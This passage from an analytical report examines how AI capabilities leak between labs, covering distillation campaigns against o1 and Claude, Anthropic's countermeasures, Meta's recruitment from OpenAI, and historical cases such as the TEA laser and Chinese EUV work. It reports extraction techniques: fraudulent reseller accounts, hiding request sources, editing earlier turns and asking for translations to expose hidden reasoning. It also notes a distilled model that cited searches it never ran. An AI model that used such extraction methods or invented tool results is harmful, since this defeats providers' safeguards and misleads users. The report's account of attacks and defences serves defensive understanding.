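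In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a general-purpose Qwen model on 10,750 examples in English and Chinese, built from about 5,000 of o1's maths solutions. o1's style of reasoning carried over to new subjects, but the Qwen model gained no knowledge from the training. Experts rated its answers to planning questions higher than before (88% against 81.6% on one set). Its accuracy on factual questions did not improve, partly because its answers now included made-up results from searches it had not run. Its score on one safety test fell from 92% to 86.5%, while its score on another rose slightly.

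Although their own distillation succeeded, Huang and colleagues warned that a student model can't do better than its teacher, that labs relying on distillation would neglect the infrastructure and research they need to make their own advances, and that young researchers would learn what works without learning why. They also thought other teams were distilling o1 without admitting it. They rated the openness of seven attempts to replicate o1, and gave DeepSeek-R1-Lite 20 points out of 100 and Moonshot's k0-math 16. Outsiders therefore couldn't rule out distillation in these two early efforts, though a low openness score isn't evidence of it.

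Huang and colleagues also guessed that o1's real breakthrough was better ways of searching for solutions and using computing power when answering. Two months later, R1 matched o1 without any search. They had copied much of o1's ability but apparently still had the wrong idea of how OpenAI had produced it.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had tricked o1 into revealing its hidden reasoning and trained on that reasoning. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

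On 12 February 2026 OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including routing requests through third parties to hide their source. OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. Taipei Times describes the memo as being about the training of R1's successor, so it could be accurate without contradicting what DeepSeek told the referees.

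Yusuf Mahmood, a policy researcher, was more definite in testimony to the same committee that April, calling R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named 12 American models from which they said DeepSeek had distilled data to train R1 and its base model, V3.

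At least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, came out after R1, so they can only have helped later versions. Of the models already available, GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't write long chains of thought before answering, and o1 is not on the list. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but what they published doesn't show that R1 learned to reason from o1.

The reproductions Lewis Tunstall pointed to support DeepSeek but are not conclusive, because most started from Alibaba's Qwen models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that Alibaba researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. If the Qwen base models were also trained on such material, the reproductions were not completely free of OpenAI's influence either. Such material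 probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, since R1-Zero's scores rose steeply while it was learning from its own attempts.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

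In September Anthropic reported seven distillation campaigns against Claude since February. Alibaba's was by far the largest, with 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

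| Lab | Exchanges | Reported by Anthropic | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | 151 million | September 2026 | Claude's chains of thought |

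DeepSeek gave Claude completed responses and asked it to write out reasoning that might have led to them. This produced chains of thought in bulk, even though Claude's real ones stayed hidden. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so Claude acted as a reward model for reinforcement learning. According to The Hacker News, some labs bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, who had saved them without the users' knowledge.

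Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, faster than almost any recruit could start work.

The number of exchanges is a crude measure of benefit. Lambert assumed that each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150–400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is far more than the roughly 20 billion in the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert's institute built. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long, it collected between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much, and Lambert suspects a small team was experimenting.

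### Defences, and what they have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect the chain of thought. Anthropic had tested how much the chain of thought helps distillers by training student models on Claude Opus 4.8's output, according to Xu's report on the new defences (2026) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A student that saw the full chain of thought scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student that saw only summaries scored 71.8%, which suggests that summaries are less useful for training but still well worth having.

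Anthropic's defences against distillation have three layers. First, new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation with some of the latest models, which distillers had done to get the models to reveal hidden reasoning, and older models can't read newer models' reasoning. Second, classifiers look for and block extraction attempts, such as requests to translate the reasoning into another language. Third, Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying and charges them for blocked requests, and it has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Xu reports that these measures cost Anthropic meaningful revenue, because distillers would have bought trillions of tokens.

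A 90% cut may not be enough, because it would still leave a campaign the size of Alibaba's with the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three campaigns that alarmed Anthropic in February. Distillers can also switch to less protected models, so Anthropic has urged other companies to build similar defences.

The US government has mostly issued warnings. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China and others of distillation campaigns, ASIS International reports. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that companies watch for suspicious accounts, share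 what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress was considering two measures that would keep Chinese models out of government systems. These might reduce the reward for distilling but wouldn't prevent it.

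The first sign that the companies' defences are slowing anyone down came in late November. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because the safeguards had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had hoped to release it by the end of the year, but new American limits on renting chips abroad could push it into 2027. The company still released GLM-5.4 that same week, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

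### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Anthropic is slightly more cautious, attributing the labs' advances to distillation "in significant part". Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

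Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to what these labs achieve. It can help a lab catch up quickly in an area where it has no training process of its own, but the best models now also need a great deal of reinforcement learning. In that stage a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's answers, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Even a lab that has distilled perfectly still has to pay for this stage and know how to run it.

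Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes distillation as a way to start a model off in a new domain before a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Teams building open models have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also says that a frontier model's outputs give reasoning a good start, but argues that losing them would not hold Chinese labs back very much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large companies with plenty of their own data.

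NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its flagship model. But Lambert thinks the dates make it likely that Fable 5 had no effect. The agencies can see evidence that Lambert can't, but their list for R1 suggests they were careless about which version of a model each teacher could have influenced.

Everyone involved has a stake in the question. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that distillation hides how much those controls constrain Chinese labs. Lambert builds open models, which depend heavily on training data that other models generate. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says the question still lacks a good analysis. Counting exchanges can't answer it, because the same data might save one lab months of work and another almost none.

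If Chinese labs keep up their pace after Anthropic's October defences cut off most of their access, distillation can't have been the core of their strategy. But a slowdown in 2027 could come from either the defences or the chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, five weeks after Anthropic announced its results. The best remaining evidence may come from comparing labs, since Alibaba seems to have distilled about a thousand times as much from Claude as DeepSeek had by February.

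### What distillation leaves for a departing researcher to add

A rival can distil a model without help from a former employee, so distillation reduces marginal leakage wherever the rival cares only about matching the model's performance. In the illustrative model from the first section, departures saved a rival one month out of four. Suppose that distillation doubles the rate at which channels other than departures deliver the ability, from 1/4 to 1/2 per month. The wait without departures falls to two months, and departures now save only 2 − 1/(1/2 + 1/12), or 0.29 months, about nine days. Defences that stopped distillation would bring the saving back up to a month, making the lab's former employees more valuable to rivals that had relied on distillation.

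A rival also needs access to the model, either directly from the lab or through a reseller, and can't start distilling it until the lab offers it to someone. A former employee doesn't have to wait for that, and may even know about models the lab keeps for internal use.

A student model is less certain to stay behind its teacher than Huang and colleagues thought. Lambert points out that Sonnet, a smaller Claude model, was once ahead of Opus, the larger model that had helped train it. A student can improve further through carefully selected data and its own reinforcement learning, but this takes knowledge that the teacher's answers don't contain, such as which rewards a model will learn to exploit and what a failing run looks like. A lab with millions of distilled examples and weak reinforcement learning would probably gain more from one experienced recruit than from another million examples.

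## Anthropic and Meta: what hired researchers brought

Former OpenAI employees, including some who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired at least seven OpenAI researchers, three of whom had been central to o1. Both companies therefore had people who knew OpenAI's methods firsthand, which DeepSeek and ByteDance apparently did not. Neither company was obviously faster than the teams that copied OpenAI's work without such people, though both were trying to do more than copy it.

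### Anthropic's founders and GPT-3

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was previously OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled that his group left OpenAI at the end of 2020. They had been among the first to conclude that language models would keep improving with more data and computation. They had measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and expected it to hold for models costing billions.

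By then the GPT-3 paper had been public for seven months, so the architecture and main settings were no longer secret. The founders brought their experience training GPT-3 and their confidence that a bigger model would be worth the money. Cottier thinks this confidence was the main thing Google and DeepMind had lacked.

There is little evidence of how soon Anthropic had a comparable model. One commenter on Cottier's series guessed that Anthropic matched GPT-3 internally in mid-2021, when the company was about six months old. The commenter gave no source, and Anthropic had no public model to test at the time. Amodei said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic therefore had a model it could have sold less than two years after its founders left OpenAI.

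Even if the commenter is right, Anthropic needed about 13 months from the publication of the GPT-3 paper. AI21 Labs took about 12 months and Microsoft and Nvidia about 14, without the researchers who wrote that paper. Anthropic's six months from founding look more impressive, because it also had to raise money, recruit staff and find chips in that time.

The same commenter mentioned Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation that also employed former OpenAI staff. Redwood had not reproduced GPT-2, because it had never tried to train a large language model from scratch. Hiring former employees leads to a replication only if the new employer wants one and can pay for the computing.

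Marginal leakage is hard to define for Anthropic, because the company would not have existed if its founders had not left OpenAI. Ideas the founders had after leaving also went to Anthropic instead of OpenAI. At Anthropic they developed constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. No one leaked this idea from OpenAI, but OpenAI lost the chance to have it first.

The founders' inside knowledge also went out of date. They left OpenAI too early to learn how it would build o1, and Amodei acknowledged in the interview that OpenAI was first with reasoning models.

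### Whom Meta hired

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Critics widely panned it, and Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise some of its benchmark scores (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Llama 4 answered without a long chain of thought, and Meta still had no reasoning model seven months after o1-preview and more than two months after DeepSeek published how it trained R1.

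This is some of the best evidence that public information is not always enough. Meta had plenty of chips and engineers, and researchers there had tried reinforcement learning on maths problems as early as March 2024. But a company can fail to pursue an available technique for many reasons, including bad management.

In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then tried to recruit researchers from rival labs. Kahn reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares, and Reuters (2025) reported Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered OpenAI's employees bonuses of $100 million.

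Four OpenAI researchers signed with Meta on 27 June, according to Fortune (2025). Within days, Zuckerberg announced a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo that Fortune obtained. The Decoder lists eleven recruits, seven of them from OpenAI. OpenAI's o1 credits list three of those seven among the 21 foundational contributors.

| Recruit from OpenAI | Foundational contributor to o1? | Other work at OpenAI |
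|---|---|---|
| Hongyu Ren | Yes | GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini |
| Shengjia Zhao | Yes | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Trapit Bansal | Yes | Not listed |
| Ji Lin | No | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini |
| Shuchao Bi | No | Voice mode for GPT-4o |
| Huiwen Chang | No | Image generation for GPT-4o |
| Jiahui Yu | No | Co-led the multimodal team |

The other four included Jack Rae, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind, and Joel Pobar, who returned to Meta from Anthropic.

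By the time these researchers moved, o1 had been out for nine months, and most of what they knew about its basic method had been published. Their experience with o3 and o4-mini was more recent. They may also have known about research that OpenAI had not yet turned into a product, which would have been the hardest knowledge for Meta to get any other way.

### How Muse Spark compared with the frontier

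Meta released Muse Spark, its first reasoning model, on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after the first OpenAI researchers signed. Given what had happened with Llama 4, outside tests matter more than Meta's own. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester with early access, gave the model 52 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher.

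Muse Spark's results were uneven. It scored 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 44.7% for Gemini and 41.6% for GPT-5.4. It was weaker at agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task using software tools. On Artificial Analysis's test of realistic office tasks, it was rated 1,427, well behind GPT-5.4 at 1,676 but ahead of Gemini at 1,320. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and long agentic tasks.

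Meta's next models closed most of the remaining gap. Artificial Analysis scored the April model 52 at release but 43 by August, so the table compares Meta with the leader only on scores from the same report.

| Model | Released | Months after the first hires | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 9 | Behind the best models of three companies |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 13 | 54, against 61 for Claude Opus 5 |
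| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 14 | 62, against 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | 15 | Close to the best models |

The August and September scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* and *Muse Spark 1.3* (both 2026). The September score is for a version that only Meta's partners could use, and the public version scored 61. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) placed Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

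### Why the hires can't take all the credit

A simple comparison of times makes recruits from the originator look useless.

| Model | Developer | Counted from | Time | Known recruits from the originator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Meta | Start of the project | 78 days | None |
| A match for GPT-3 | Anthropic | Founding | About 6 months (a guess) | The founders |
| R1 | DeepSeek | Release of o1-preview | 130 days | None |
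| DAPO | ByteDance | Release of R1 | 56 days | None |
| Muse Spark | Meta | First OpenAI hires | 285 days | Seven |

But the tasks were very different. DeepSeek had a strong base model nearly ready when o1-preview appeared, and ByteDance trained a small model to do maths. Meta set out to match the newest models in almost everything, while those models kept improving. It also rebuilt its pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that this took nine months, so the rebuild would have begun at about the time the recruits arrived.

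Comparing Meta with its own past gives stronger evidence that the recruits helped, since Meta was already rich when it produced Llama 4. But too much else changed at the same time to isolate their effect. Meta committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure. It trained Muse Wonder in Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). It also had a new head of AI and a stake in a large data supplier. In March 2026 it added another engineering unit to build, among other things, what an internal memo called a "data engine" for its models.

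Meta began hiring researchers in large numbers because Llama 4 had gone badly. After an unusually poor model, the next one would probably have been better even with the same staff. The published literature had also improved, as ByteDance had released its fixes for reinforcement learning in March 2025, three months before the first hires.

Meta's technical claims don't show how much its recruits contributed either. The company says its new pretraining recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Amodei estimated in March 2025 that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and RAND cites an estimate that it halves every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. A tenfold gain in one year is well above either estimate. But Llama 4 was already behind when it came out, so some of the gain must have come from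 adopting methods that other labs were using. Some of those methods were public, and the recruits may have supplied others.

Meta also reports that it now gets "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning, which it calls notoriously unstable at large scale. Three people who had built o1 could well have helped with this. But one technique Meta describes, a penalty for thinking too long, closely resembles one Moonshot published in January 2025.

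A rough comparison with Moonshot shows that Meta's way of catching up was not the only one. Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 57 in August 2026, three points above Meta's model at the time. Moonshot had much less money than Meta to spend on chips or researchers, though American agencies accuse it of distilling Claude.

The recruits probably made more difference to how good Muse Spark was than to whether Meta could build a reasoning model at all. With R1's recipe, ByteDance's code and Meta's chips, a competent team could have built a basic reasoning model by the end of 2025. Improving such a model until it ranks fourth in the world involves thousands of decisions that aren't described in any paper. Nobody outside Meta can tell how many of those decisions the people from OpenAI improved.

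### What employers pay for

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* argues that, besides technical knowledge that papers or code could contain, the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other sought-after scientists.

Very little of this is a secret that belongs to a former employer. Someone with good judgement about experiments would be worth hiring from a university, if universities could run experiments of that size. Huge pay packages are therefore poor evidence of how much confidential knowledge recruits bring with them. A recruit also doesn't need to have a dramatic effect to justify the pay. If Meta spends $100 billion on computing, a researcher who costs $200 million covers that cost by making the computing 0.2% more productive.

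Some secrets, however, are small enough to carry in one's head. In the March 2025 interview, Amodei warned that among the labs' algorithmic secrets "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against Chinese industrial espionage, but the point applies to departing employees too.

Amodei didn't explain how he arrived at $100 million, but a trick could be worth that much if, for example, it saved 10% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. If costs fall fourfold a year, ordinary progress saves the same 10% in about four weeks. A recruit who brought the trick to a rival that lacked only this would therefore help it catch up on cost about four weeks sooner. The recruit could do more damage with several such tricks, or with one that made something possible rather than cheaper.

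### One recruit or a whole team

Anthropic's founders worked together at OpenAI and left as a group. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI on his own in June 2026. Within about a day of that move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Companies can also get a team by buying a start-up mainly for its staff, which is called an acqui-hire. Google had previously paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the team at Character.ai, and Nvidia acqui-hired the team behind Essential AI.

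A team can be worth much more than the same number of people who scatter, because training a frontier model takes many kinds of know-how and no single employee has them all. Suppose a method depends on ten unpublished pieces of know-how, and each person who worked on it has a 30% chance of knowing any given piece. One recruit brings three pieces on average. Seven recruits, as many as Meta hired from OpenAI, bring

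10 × (1 − 0.7^7) = 9.2 pieces,

and the chance that they have all ten is (1 − 0.7^7)^10, or 42%. For a lone recruit it is about six in a million. If the seven went to seven different companies, each company would get about three pieces.

The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's knowledge is independent of the others'. Close colleagues know many of the same things, so seven people from one small group would cover less than calculated, and seven with complementary jobs would cover more. A good engineering team could also work out a missing piece or two by experiment.

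Teams also have habits and trust that take time to rebuild. Meta's recruits were only partly an established team, since several had worked together at OpenAI but they joined people from Google, Anthropic and Scale AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several prized recruits soon left Meta, some of them for OpenAI. Anyone who went back could have taken knowledge of Meta's work with them.

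One departure can also be followed by others from the same team. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic soon afterwards. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind. The first resignation from a close group may therefore put more of a lab's knowledge at risk than that one person holds.

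### How many people move

Nolan's figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, at least 60% joined a direct rival, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

| Lab | People hired for each one who left | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
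| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | About 12 | Second quarter of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |

These ratios depend on how fast a lab hires as much as on how well it keeps people. A lab that hires 2,200 people and loses 100 has the same ratio as one that hires 440 and loses 20, but five times as many people have left the first lab, taking what they know with them. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, who may know the most about a lab's plans.

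DeepMind's ratio fell while the company was restricting what its researchers could publish and had put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Zeki's researchers suspect that the restrictions made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to do open research. If so, restrictions meant to reduce leakage through publications may have increased leakage through departing researchers. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, such as low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public.

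### What the courts have found

Lawsuits contain a few specific claims about what departing employees took. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information to new jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

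xAI filed a revised complaint focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed that too on 15 June, this time with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file the same claims again. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

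The rulings concern what OpenAI did, so they don't settle whether Li took xAI's secrets. xAI has sued Li separately, and by February the FBI was also pursuing a criminal case. Sarah Tishler, of the law firm Beck Reed Riden, said Li could stay silent, which xAI might use against Li in the civil case, or answer questions and risk helping the prosecutors.

The dismissals matter for leakage in general mainly because they show how hard it is to hold a new employer responsible. Most of the know-how that people take with them, including the judgement that employers seem to value most, probably doesn't appear in the court cases because it leaves no copied files to trace. The cases also can't establish how much sooner a rival learned something, because a judge can decide whether someone took a secret without asking when the rival would have discovered it on its own.

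More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple claims in a lawsuit that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from people it was considering hiring. If that is true, even candidates who stayed at Apple could have leaked something useful in an interview.

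## The TEA laser and EUV lithography: when written descriptions were not enough

ByteDance needed only eight weeks to turn DeepSeek's paper on R1 into a working method. Other technologies have been much harder to learn from written descriptions. In the early 1970s, British physicists could read about the new TEA laser but could not build one without help from people who already had one working. More recently, China has relied on former employees of the Dutch company ASML to build a prototype EUV lithography machine, the world's most complex chip-making machine.

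### Seven laboratories and one laser

A gas laser needs an electrical discharge to energise its gas. Higher gas pressure allows a more powerful beam, but it also tends to make the discharge collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. In early 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the discharge across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. The military kept the device secret until early 1970, when the laboratory announced it as the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser.

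The TEA laser should have been easy to copy, since the equipment cost £500 to £2,000 and anyone who had built the simpler of its two versions could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how the skill of building one reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to: a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

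Most of the British scientists first heard of the TEA laser from a short item in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A more detailed journal article followed in June, and about 13 papers a quarter then cited it. Some scientists also had unpublished reports. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with one.

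Collins found the laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, a method that could easily miss a team that had worked alone. To check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no such team. The sample is still small, and he admits that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to look for unwritten knowledge.

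### What the papers left out

Some authors deliberately left out details. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article shows you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists could also answer visitors' questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask might miss the important part.

In other cases the experts didn't know what mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer (roughly, how strongly it resists changes in current), which people then thought insignificant. For another design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory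 used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Builders could also copy a crucial feature without noticing it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's later work, discusses his example of scientists who copied the short electrical lead at the top of a working laser without knowing that its inductance was important. It argues that this is hardly tacit knowledge if nobody knew it. Whether it counts as tacit knowledge matters little for leakage, because people who copied the device got the short lead that those working from the article might have missed.

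Two people told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. If AI is similar, a rival would get far more practical help from someone who had trained a reasoning model than from a colleague who had only heard how it was done. That would be another reason to expect little such help from Leike and Schulman, whom OpenAI does not credit on o1.

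Scientists could share know-how through personal contact without changing employers. Of the 12 transfers that Collins mapped, eight happened through visits and telephone calls, and four involved longer stays, such as fellowships and student placements. Rival AI companies don't usually let each other's engineers inspect a training run, so hiring may be their easiest way to get the same kind of help.

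Laboratories could also reinvent the laser themselves. Grimbledon and a French laboratory built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians, although they seem not to have thought of the simpler one. The laser case is therefore strong evidence that a paper may not be enough to build a working device, but weaker evidence that the inventors' help was the only way to succeed.

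### A measurement that took 20 years to repeat

Physicists at Moscow State University reported around 1980 that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time. They measured quality factors of up to 400 million. The quality factor is higher the more slowly the vibration dies away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western groups got no higher than about 50 million until the summer of 1999, when a team at Glasgow University, working alongside a Russian physicist, passed 100 million.

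Some of what Glasgow had been missing was already in print. A book by the Russian group recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the supporting thread touched the crystal. It also showed a crystal hanging from a very short thread, but a reader could easily assume the diagram was not to scale. The book also could not convey exactly how much grease to use. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

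He also taught the Glasgow team patience. They had tended to accept a disappointing reading after a morning's work, while he would make tiny adjustments for days. Just as importantly, the first exchange of visits, in 1998, convinced them that the Russian results were real, although neither visit produced a high reading. That confidence kept them trying through months of failure. In AI, a released model can give everyone the same confidence at once.

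### ASML's engineers and the Chinese prototype

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer circuits, and ASML is the only company that sells them. Each machine costs about $250 million. It fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, then focuses the light with mirrors that take months to make. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but its machines weren't producing chips for sale until nearly two decades later.

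ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. But Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and that the work would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' intimate knowledge of the technology.

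The engineers joined through a recruitment drive that China began in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. Many were recently retired and born in China. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology, and his team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Some recruits worked under false names. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, but the company has found these hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing.

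To measure the recruits' contribution, we would need to know how far Chinese researchers had got without them. Reuters reports no EUV results from before 2019, so we have no baseline, only the opinion of people close to the project. The recruits also had help from about 100 recent graduates, who took apart and reassembled components from lithography machines, and from thousands of engineers across China. The project bought parts from older ASML machines second-hand and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. A Chinese research institute, not a former ASML employee, is credited with getting the light into the machine's optical system.

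By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype's main weakness was its optics. ASML gets its optics from the German company Zeiss, so someone could know ASML's machine very well without knowing how to make its mirrors. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

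Progress since then has been slow. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the prototype as having produced no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made, but *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put mass production three to five years away. The Korea Herald's headline that month was *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

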